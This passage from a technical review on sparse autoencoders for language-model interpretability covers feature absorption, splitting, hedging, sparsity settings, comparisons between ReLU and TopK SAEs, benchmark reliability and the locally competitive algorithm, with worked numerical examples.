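A limit on active latents can also have the opposite effect, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives when this should happen for a parent feature such as fruit, with children such as apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is the parent's direction u plus α times a direction of its own. On a given input, c is the number of active children, and λ is the penalty for each active latent.

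| Latents used | Number active | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each active child | c | 0 | λc |
| Only the parent's | 1 | α²c | λ + α²c |

The parent's latent alone is cheaper when λ is greater than

α²c/(c − 1)

For example, with α = 0.5 and three active children, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375, where both options have a loss of 1.125. Ignoring the differences between the children and their parent becomes the better option sooner when more children are active at once and when those differences are smaller.

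The formula agreed with simulated data in all 30 settings tested, with a largest error of about 5 percent. But the simulation calculated the same two quantities as the formula, on random inputs and without any training, so agreement was close to guaranteed. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual children.

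The evidence from a real model is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction about which latents would fire most strongly in SAEs for Pythia-160M. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41, and traced the discrepancy to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure that compares decoder directions. On families not used to develop it, the measure gave correlations of −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, both in the predicted direction. This is reasonable evidence about how the dictionary represents families, but it doesn't show whether latents fire when they should.

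Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the replacement of children by their parent, the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it. The alternative in *HiPACE*, one latent for each child, is close to Chanin and colleagues' absorption because every child's latent contains the parent's direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured.

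The two results are compatible. A token such as "short" is only one word, so c = 1, and using the parent's latent alone gives a loss of λ + α², while using the child's latent alone gives a loss of only λ. A faithful description would use one latent for the parent and another for what is distinctive about each active child. Like the children's latents alone, it would have no error, but it would need c + 1 latents instead of c, so its loss would always be higher by λ.

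## When does a concept split into narrower ones, and when do concepts merge?

How finely an SAE divides concepts depends on the size of its dictionary and on how many latents can fire at once. If the dictionary is large and few latents can fire, combinations of features tend to get latents of their own. If the dictionary is too small, a single latent blends several features.

### Counting combinations

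Imagine that each input shows one object with a colour, a shape and a size. Each attribute has four possible values, and each of the 12 values has its own direction in activation space. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different objects. The number of latents that an SAE needs to reconstruct all of them exactly, ignoring the offset, depends on k:

| k | Latents that are enough | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
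| 1 | 64 | whole objects, such as "small red triangle" |
| 2 | 20 | 16 pairs of colour and shape, and 4 sizes |
| 3 | 12 | single values, such as "red" |

With k = 1, each object activates exactly one latent, so the dictionary partitions the data as k-means does. An SAE with four latents might sort the objects by colour. With 16 latents it could separate every combination of colour and shape, and with 64 it could separate every object. The "red" latent would split into four latents and then into 16, and no general "red" latent would remain. With k = 3, a single "red" latent can fire on all 16 red objects.

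*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general limit on the number of concepts. If each concept is identified by a different set of latents firing together, there can't be more concepts than sets. Twelve latents can form 12 sets of one latent, but 298 sets of up to three. Under TopK, each set can contain at most k latents, however wide the dictionary is.

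Allowing three latents to fire doesn't guarantee that the SAE will learn single values, though. If the dictionary has latents to spare, it can also represent "red triangle" with one latent instead of two, which is called composition. An L1 penalty or a low k can favour composition for the same reason as absorption, because fewer latents need to fire. But absorption needs one feature that rarely or never occurs without the other, while composition can join completely independent features.

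Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, warned that the sparsity penalty could favour common combinations of features over the individual features. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) then found composed latents in toy models.

Composition is limited because it uses up latents and fixes the ratio between the features. If "red" has strength 1 and "triangle" has strength 0.5, an equal mixture leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. Composition should therefore be most common in large dictionaries and for features that are present or absent rather than varying in strength.

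### From one base64 latent to many

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first described splitting in SAEs. The researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

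One of the three fired more on letters, and another fired more on digits. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they decoded the strings it fired on and found that they contained ordinary text.

The split between letters and digits corresponds to a real difference in the model's predictions. A digit can't follow a single-digit token in base64, because the tokenizer would have joined the two into one token. The digit latent therefore raised the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter latent did.

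Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features with less specific latents and could serve as a summary. But when they followed latents for mathematical and scientific text through larger dictionaries, some split while others merged, so the latents did not form a simple tree of ever finer categories.

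### Testing for canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether larger dictionaries approach an ideal, or canonical, set of units. A set is called canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). Most of the experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so they classified these latents as novel.

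By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them, which fired on "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. So the smallest SAE was missing some concepts, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Other latents resembled several latents in the smallest SAE at once, which suggested composition.

Leask and colleagues looked for composition directly by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

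The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced them with the closest latents from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is fairly strong evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are partly composed of more general ones.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the latents unexplained. It is also an SAE with a limit on active latents, so the parts it finds could be compositions too. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

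### When the dictionary is too small

A small dictionary avoids some splitting but causes feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of features that have no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with two orthogonal features and an SAE with one latent. The first feature was present in 25 percent of inputs, and the experiments varied how often the second appeared with and without it.

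| Relation | Second feature's frequency, with and without the first | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% and 20% | the first feature only |
| Nested | 20% and 0% | the first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% and 10% | a mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first only under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% and 20% | the first, minus some of the second |

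The parent latent takes on part of the child's direction because doing so lowers the average reconstruction error. Suppose that 30 percent of inputs contain only the parent and 10 percent contain both parent and child. A clean parent latent reconstructs the first group perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10 over all inputs. Adding 0.3 of the child's direction to the latent raises the error on the first group to 0.08 but lowers it on the second to 0.45, so the average falls to 0.07.

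A stronger L1 penalty helps keep positively correlated features separate, because a latent that mixes them also fires when the second feature occurs alone. It doesn't help with nested features. The child never occurs without the parent, so mixing the child into the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire on more inputs.

Hedging gives the parent latent's encoder row a positive weight on the child, while absorption gives it a negative one. Hedging also changes the parent's decoder column, but absorption does not, so *Feature Hedging* used decoder columns to measure hedging in real SAEs. The test adds 64 latents to a trained SAE, continues training both the original and the enlarged SAE, and measures how much more the old decoder columns shift along the new latents' directions than along random ones.

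In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider dictionaries, but it was still above zero with 65,536. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages caused the largest loss in a latent for "rel", an attribute used to link to them. The general latent had apparently contained some of the narrower concept until that concept got its own latent. Making a dictionary smaller to prevent absorption therefore increases this kind of mixing.

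### Setting k too low or too high

Even a dictionary with enough latents mixes features if too few can fire. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that a small shortfall is enough, using a toy model with five features, two of them present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 learned every feature. When another SAE started from that correct solution but with k = 1.8, training moved it away, and the latents for four of the features took on part of the fifth, which was correlated with all four.

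If the correlation was negative, each latent instead contained a negative component of the other concept. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so this could affect many latents.

Setting k too high also causes mixing, but does less damage than setting it too low. In the 50-feature toy model from the previous section, an SAE with k = 18 still learned many features correctly, whereas with k = 5 every latent was mixed. Starting training at k = 20 and lowering it to 11, the average number of features present, gave correct latents, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many latents wrong. This is a good reason to start high, as Makhzani and Frey did with k-sparse autoencoders, though they did so to avoid dead units.

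Reconstruction error can't be used to detect that k is too low, because mixing features reduces it. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes another test, which averages the absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair of latents. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions overlap and the average rises. In the toy model, the average was lowest when k equaled the true number of active features.

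The test gave a rougher estimate on real models. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

But one of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so the test is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU can partly avoid this problem because each latent has its own threshold. In the toy model, a JumpReLU SAE's L0 stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalties.

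The right k also depends on the size of the dictionary. When *Sparse but Wrong* gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best k was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. A k of 11 would have been too high. Even at 7.6, the latents contained parts of the features left out, because choosing k well doesn't eliminate hedging. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes at one fixed k therefore changes both how many concepts have latents and how well k suits the dictionary.

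### Is splitting a choice of resolution?

On one view, dictionary size is like a microscope's magnification. A small SAE gives an overview, a large one shows detail, and neither is wrong. This works well for base64, where someone can start with the general latent and then look at the finer ones to see what distinctions the model makes. It works less well for composition, because if "red" is spread over latents for red triangles, red squares and red circles, it may not be obvious that these latents belong together, and each also belongs with other latents for the same shape. Hedging also prevents small dictionaries from being faithful overviews.

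A more sceptical view is that the finer units are artefacts of the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe data with no multi-scale structure, on which a random dictionary with 1,000 latents still achieves a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary. Dorrell shows that, with an L1 penalty, widening the dictionary eventually gives every direction in the data its own latent. Such a dictionary would be closer to a list of the inputs than to a set of concepts. However, the guarantee behind this result requires an impractically wide dictionary, with about 500 billion latents for a million activation vectors.

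Practical dictionaries show a milder version. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. As dictionary size increased from 4,000 to 32,000, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion. A method that breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, regardless of how many were available. This suggests that much of the growth comes from the dictionary method, but the two methods count different things, so the smaller number isn't necessarily the true number of concepts.

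*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case for real units. It assumes that a model's activations are sparse sums of atomic features and proves that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more and more of these atoms, starting with the most common. Latents from a small SAE should then persist in larger ones. A general latent that disappears through splitting should eventually return, once the dictionary has room for both it and the narrower latents that replaced it.

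They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. For spelling prefixes, places and species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level of the hierarchy best. As predicted, some parent features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again. The later improvement is hard to explain if larger dictionaries only split concepts into narrower ones.

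In theory, if every combination of features occurs and their strengths vary freely, no exact dictionary can use fewer latents per input than the atoms do, so composition can't make it sparser. The 64-latent dictionary for coloured shapes can use one latent per object instead of three only because every value there has a fixed strength. Real features probably fall between these two cases, and SAEs don't have to be exact, so some composition could remain.

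These results conflict less with those of Leask and colleagues than the titles suggest. The atomic theory predicts novel latents in larger SAEs. The disagreement is over the composed latents, and sparsity may explain part of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's result requires a suitable number of active latents, whereas Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 had an L0 of 35 to 44 at every size. If that was too low, we would expect composed latents even if the atoms exist. Embedding models also may not organise concepts in the same way as a layer that processes one token at a time.

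An experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* shows a risk of simply relaxing the sparsity pressure. A small network learned three artificial tasks that could involve only a limited number of useful features. With a moderate L1 penalty, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a very weak penalty it kept rising. Too strong a penalty suppressed the features entirely.

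The training objective can split real concepts, so splitting is poor evidence that a model has no stable ones. It is also poor evidence that the model uses the narrower latents separately, even if each one makes sense. The evidence for separate use is stronger than usual for the base64 digits, because their effect on the next token differs in a way that the tokenizer explains. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the narrower latents from one split reported in GPT-2 Small have distinct causal roles.

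## Do harder rules cause more absorption in trained models?

In trained SAEs, dictionary size and the number of active latents seem to affect absorption more than the selection rule does. Comparisons of ReLU with TopK have given opposite results, largely because researchers score absorption differently.

### Measuring splits and absorption

Nearly all the evidence from language models comes from asking a model for the first letter of a word. This task is useful because the answer is easy to check and every word is a child of its first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activation vector at the new word, then trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80 percent of the words and tested it on the rest.

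An SAE may split a letter between several latents, as it did with lower-case and upper-case "L". Overlooking one of the two would make the split look like absorption. To find all the pieces, Chanin and colleagues trained probes limited to one latent, then two, and so on up to 15. If an extra latent raised the F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as another piece of the split. For "L", the second latent raised the F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The latents that pass this test are the letter's main latents.

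Absorption is harder to measure. Chanin and colleagues took the words for which the probe identified the correct letter but none of the main latents fired. For each active latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted a word as absorbed if the largest effect exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0 and the direction of the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate for a letter is the fraction of its correctly classified words that are absorbed.

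The "starts with S" latent failed to fire on the word "short", and this case easily passes this test. Zeroing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, no other latent had an effect near 0.5, and the cosine similarity was 0.12.

The rate underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and words where several latents together absorb the feature. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers, so ablating a latent at the original word barely affects the answer. Absorption may be just as common in later layers, but this method can't detect it there.

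Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a sum. Each active latent adds some amount along the probe's direction. Let M be the total from the main latents and O the total from all other latents that add a positive amount. If M is smaller than the activation vector's own component along that direction, the word's score is

O / (O + M)

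and otherwise it is 0. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. This version works in every layer and counts partial absorption, but it doesn't check whether the model uses the information.

Here is an invented example with four words, each with a component of 10 along the "starts with S" direction.

| Word | From the main latent | From other latents | Absorbed, by ablation? | Score, by sum |
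|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 10 | 0 | no | 0 |
| seven | 6 | 4, from one latent | no | 0.4 |
| short | 0 | 9, from one latent | yes | 1 |
| stale | 0 | 9, from ten latents equally | no | 1 |
| All four | | | 25 percent | 0.6 |

The two methods give different results for "seven", where absorption is partial, and for "stale", where no single latent has taken over. The difference on "stale" matters a great deal when comparing ReLU with TopK.

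### Wider and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues' largest experiment used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. They tested all of its residual stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Absorption and splitting were both more common at lower L0, and absorption was also more common in the wider dictionaries. The results showed no clear trend across layers but differed widely between letters.

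None of these SAEs had latents that recognised letters as well as the probes did. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as "z" doing best at the lowest L0. Any single L0 for the whole dictionary will therefore not be the best one for some letters.

Chanin and colleagues also switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a random other letter, to see whether the model would change its answer. This worked better in dictionaries with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. This could be because other latents also represented the first letter of some words, but Chanin and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

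Absorption occurs in JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents never have to outrank each other, so it doesn't require hard competition. To see whether it occurs under other rules, Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on two small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. They found absorption in all of these SAEs. They set out to show only this, and their results are little evidence about which rule causes more absorption. The L0 of the L1 SAEs on Llama ranged from 27 to 110, and a difference of that size can change absorption more than the rule does.

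In a more systematic comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They aimed for the same six L0 values, between 20 and 640, for each design and width. Absorption again fell as L0 rose. It grew with width in every design, though only slightly in the one with nested dictionaries.

They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, and absorption kept getting worse as the dictionaries grew. According to the atomic theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, general latents that disappear should return once the dictionary is large enough. For first letters in Gemma, either a million latents was still too few or the L0 of these SAEs was unsuitable.

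Undertraining could also explain some of the width effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. At the same L0, making a dictionary 16 times as wide gives each latent, on average, a sixteenth as many chances to learn. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wide dictionaries may be worth training for longer.

### ReLU against TopK

In the SAEBench results for 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had the worst absorption of all seven designs. This is only weak evidence in favour of hard competition, because just three of the six better designs rank latents against each other: TopK, BatchTopK and the nested version of BatchTopK. The other three are JumpReLU, Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and p-annealing.

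P-annealing is the most informative of these because it keeps the ReLU and changes only the penalty, which starts as L1 and gradually moves closer to counting active latents. This change alone reduced absorption, without making latents compete to be selected. P-annealing also consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, although Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better. Much of the ReLU SAE's poor result is therefore probably due to the L1 penalty.

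An L1 penalty rewards even partial absorption, as the earlier proof showed, while a penalty on the number of active latents does not. Karvonen and colleagues' score counts partial absorption, so dictionaries trained with L1 should do especially poorly on it.

Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result with 36 of the same SAEs. They compared ReLU and TopK at three widths and six levels of sparsity, with one SAE for each combination. Their stricter criterion for absorption requires all the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to supply at least 40 percent of the activation vector's component along the probe's direction.

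By this measure, TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40 absorbed 22 to 32 percent of words, averaged over the letters. No ReLU SAE absorbed more than 7.8 percent. Judging by these figures alone, the harder rule seems to cause several times as much absorption.

However, the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 scored well because they had no proper latent for the letter, so there was nothing to absorb. Their main latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's words, and no other latent took over the rest. The word "stale" in the earlier table is a similar case, since one method counts it as no absorption and the other as complete absorption. This probably explains most of the conflict between the two studies.

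A fairer comparison needs SAEs that have latents for letters. Zhang and colleagues give details for five SAEs, two of which have a similar L0 but different rules. The percentages below pool all words, so common letters count for more than in the averages above.

| SAE | L0 | Words absorbed | Main latent fires when a narrower one does | F1 of the main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.68 |
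| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 65% | 0.59 |

At an L0 of 40, widening the TopK dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised absorption from 4 to 41 percent. Raising the wider dictionary's L0 to 160 lowered absorption to 3 percent. The ReLU SAE of the same width had four times that much, even though its slightly higher L0 should have reduced absorption.

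So the softer rule did worse when L0 was similar and both SAEs had a usable latent for each letter. But this is only one pair of SAEs, and the gap depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues also counted the words on which a narrower latent fired and no main latent did, regardless of how much of the letter's direction the narrower latent supplied. That rate was 4 percent for TopK and 3 percent for ReLU. The F1 scores were also close.

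The TopK SAE with an L0 of 640 had no absorption, but its main latents were almost useless as letter detectors. On average, each one fired on at least half of the words for each of about nine letters. Latents that fire this broadly miss few words, so a low absorption rate alone doesn't show that they detect letters well.

### Is the general latent outranked?

If TopK causes absorption by making latents compete on each input, the parent's latent should still have a decent score on the words it misses. Zhang and colleagues looked at words on which a narrower latent fired and the parent's latent didn't. With k = 20, the parent's latent had a positive score on 85 to 96 percent of these words, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. The parent's latent had usually responded to the letter, but its score was too low to be in the top 20.

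The latent usually ranked far below the cut-off, though. With k at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger k would not have let it fire. It was close to the cut-off only with k = 20. Anyone who read scores instead of activities to fill the gaps would also find hundreds of other latents with higher scores, many presumably irrelevant.

In the ReLU SAEs, a main latent that doesn't fire must have a score of zero or less, but on these words its score was still in the top 0.3 to 3 percent of all latents. So under both rules, the encoder had learned to give the main latent a score higher than most latents' scores but too low to fire. This looks more like the derivation for larger k, where the encoder itself has to keep the parent's latent from firing, than the case of k = 1, where the ranking alone keeps it from firing.

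The narrower latents were also less narrow than the theory assumes. In the TopK SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for "s" missed 682 test words. Other latents absorbed 486 of them, and a single latent for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of those. But this latent also fires on fragments such as "estanding", and only 56 percent of the words it fires on start with "s", so it isn't strictly a child of "starts with S".

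Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption happens between overlapping concepts rather than between a parent and its child. They report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found fired mainly where its parent latent did. This follows partly from the definition, because a latent can absorb a word only if it fires where the parent latent doesn't. Stronger evidence is that about half of the words on which absorbing latents fired didn't start with the parent's letter. The proofs for strictly nested features may therefore explain only some of the absorption in real models.

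Not every gap is a case of absorption. Main latents often missed Indonesian verbs, such as those beginning with "ber-". The probe classified 84 of the missed "ber-" verbs correctly, and other latents absorbed only 1 of these. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the language model, which represents the first letter of such words only weakly. Changing the SAE's selection rule would probably not reduce these misses much.

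### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the full list of features that an SAE should find in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. At most one of a parent's children can occur at a time.

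The rest of the design imitates other difficulties of real data. A few features are common and most are rare, some tend to occur together, and the features' directions overlap. An input contains 34 features on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are features.

F1 scores measured how well each latent's firing tracked the true feature whose direction fitted it best. SAEs with nested dictionaries had the best F1, about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25, and similar results on other measures. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but learned poor latents. The main comparison also included SAEs with an L1 penalty but no plain TopK SAE.

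The tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK isn't surprising, since a BatchTopK SAE normally uses a fixed threshold after training. The tie suggests that learning a separate threshold for each latent produces much the same dictionary as sharing a fixed number of activations across a batch. It can't show what happens when latents have to outrank each other on the same input.

Linear probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. The SAEs did much worse, even though every feature was a direction, as SAE researchers usually assume. This makes it harder to attribute SAE failures to language models not representing concepts as directions.

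As L0 rose from 15 to 45, latents fired on a larger share of their features' occurrences (higher recall), but a smaller share of their activations were correct (lower precision), as in Gemma Scope. Absorption lowers recall, so it may partly explain the poor recall at low L0.

But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't measure absorption separately, and other things lower recall too. A threshold that is too high makes a latent miss weak occurrences of its feature, whether or not another latent takes over. Hedging is also likely, because there are four times as many features as latents. The ranking therefore reflects the overall quality of the latents when many features are nested. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the depth of the trees, nested dictionaries still had the best latents and matching pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

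### Which comparisons hold up?

Some of the measures in SAEBench are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures by repeating each measurement on the same SAE with different random seeds, following the scores during training, and comparing the scores that could be computed on artificial data with the true quality of SAEs from SynthSAEBench.

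Two measures failed badly, both of which use ablation to test whether an SAE keeps different concepts in separate latents. One removes the latents for an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier for professions. The other checks whether removing one class's latents affects the other classes. At their standard settings, the first ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and the second had almost no correlation with the dictionary's true quality. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, wrongly suggesting that untrained SAEs were better.

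ReLU's poor results on these two measures, which Karvonen and colleagues report alongside its poor absorption, are therefore not good evidence against it.

The most reliable measure tests how well a classifier can detect labelled concepts from a few latents, using 113 datasets. With five latents, a difference in accuracy of at least 0.008 between two SAEs exceeds the noise from a single run. For an older version with five datasets and one latent, the difference must be at least 0.035. The newer version distinguished BatchTopK SAEs from nested ones throughout training.

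Small design changes are much harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a nested SAE that differed in one setting, running each three times. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each training run, so someone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner more or less at random.

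Tests that train a classifier on latents also miss part of absorption, because they use only which latents fire and how strongly. They can detect gaps in a parent latent's firing, but not that a child's decoder direction now contains the parent's. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent contributed the wrong direction, accuracy on the older test barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857.

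Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure instead of measuring overall quality, so the audit neither supports nor undermines the absorption rankings. The effects of width and L0 are still fairly reliable because they are large and appear in both Gemma Scope and Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs, under different definitions of absorption. ReLU's last place is less reliable because the order at low L0 reverses under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK on artificial data is more reliable because it is based on known features and five training runs at each L0.

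### Separating the rule from the loss

Each of these experiments changes something besides whether latents compete. Switching from ReLU to TopK also removes the L1 penalty. Karvonen and colleagues kept the data, its order and the other training settings the same across designs, but they couldn't keep the loss the same, because ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs need a sparsity penalty. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also reach a target L0 only approximately, while TopK reaches it exactly.

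The comparison between TopK and BatchTopK in the same collection is the closest thing to a clean test, because neither needs a sparsity penalty and both had the same L0 targets. According to the earlier arithmetic, TopK should absorb more unless k is very small.

Karvonen and colleagues don't compare BatchTopK with TopK in their discussion of absorption. They report that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at an L0 below 100, and that most designs were about equal between 100 and 500. The difference in absorption between the two could easily be small too. It would count as evidence about competition only if it were larger than the variation between training runs of the same design, which none of these studies measured for absorption.

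## Does repeated inhibition work better than one-shot selection?

TopK scores every latent once and keeps the k highest. An SAE can instead let each active latent lower the scores of others that respond to the same part of the input, then compare the scores again. Repeated inhibition avoids some mistakes that overlapping directions cause, but the evidence that it produces better latents for language models is mixed. It also doesn't reliably prevent absorption, because a latent that has absorbed its parent's direction can inhibit the parent's latent as if it were a duplicate.

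### How a single ranking goes wrong

Suppose an SAE has latents for "French", "Spanish" and "question". The French and Spanish directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the question direction is at right angles to both. All three have length 1, and the encoder rows equal the decoder columns. The input is a question in French, with "French" at strength 1 and "question" at strength 0.5.

As Vafaii and colleagues point out, each latent's score is then the strength of its own feature plus interference from the others:

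scoreᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) zⱼ

Here z is a feature's true strength and d is its direction. The French latent scores 1, the Spanish latent 0.6 and the question latent 0.5. TopK with k = 2 therefore keeps French and Spanish, and the squared error is 0.61. Keeping French and question would have given zero error.

The Spanish latent's score comes entirely from evidence that the French latent already explains. With so few latents, the encoder could learn to subtract the French direction from the Spanish latent's row. But when a dictionary has more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, one fixed set of weights can't cancel every overlap.

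### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell, Johnson and colleagues published a solution in 2008, in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*. In their locally competitive algorithm, each latent has an internal state h that starts from its score and changes over repeated steps:

change in hᵢ = η × (scoreᵢ − hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) fⱼ)

The activity f is the amount by which h exceeds a threshold λ, or zero if it doesn't, and η is the step size. In the last term, each active latent inhibits every other latent in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their directions.

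With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the French question gives:

| Step | French: state | French: activity | Spanish: state | Spanish: activity | Question: activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Settled | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |

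In the first step, the French latent inhibits the Spanish one by 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, and the Spanish latent's state falls by half that amount. The Spanish latent inhibits the French one by only 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. As the Spanish latent weakens, the French latent recovers, which weakens the Spanish latent further.

The squared error ends at 0.08, all of it from shrinkage, because the threshold lowers both remaining activities by 0.2. This is the same shrinkage an L1 penalty causes, since the algorithm minimises half the squared error plus λ times the total activity.

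This competition is soft, but more selective than softmax, which would have inhibited the question latent too. Under Földiák's rule, inhibition between two units grows when they fire together too often, but here two latents whose directions are at right angles don't inhibit each other, even if they fire together on every input.

### Picking one latent at a time

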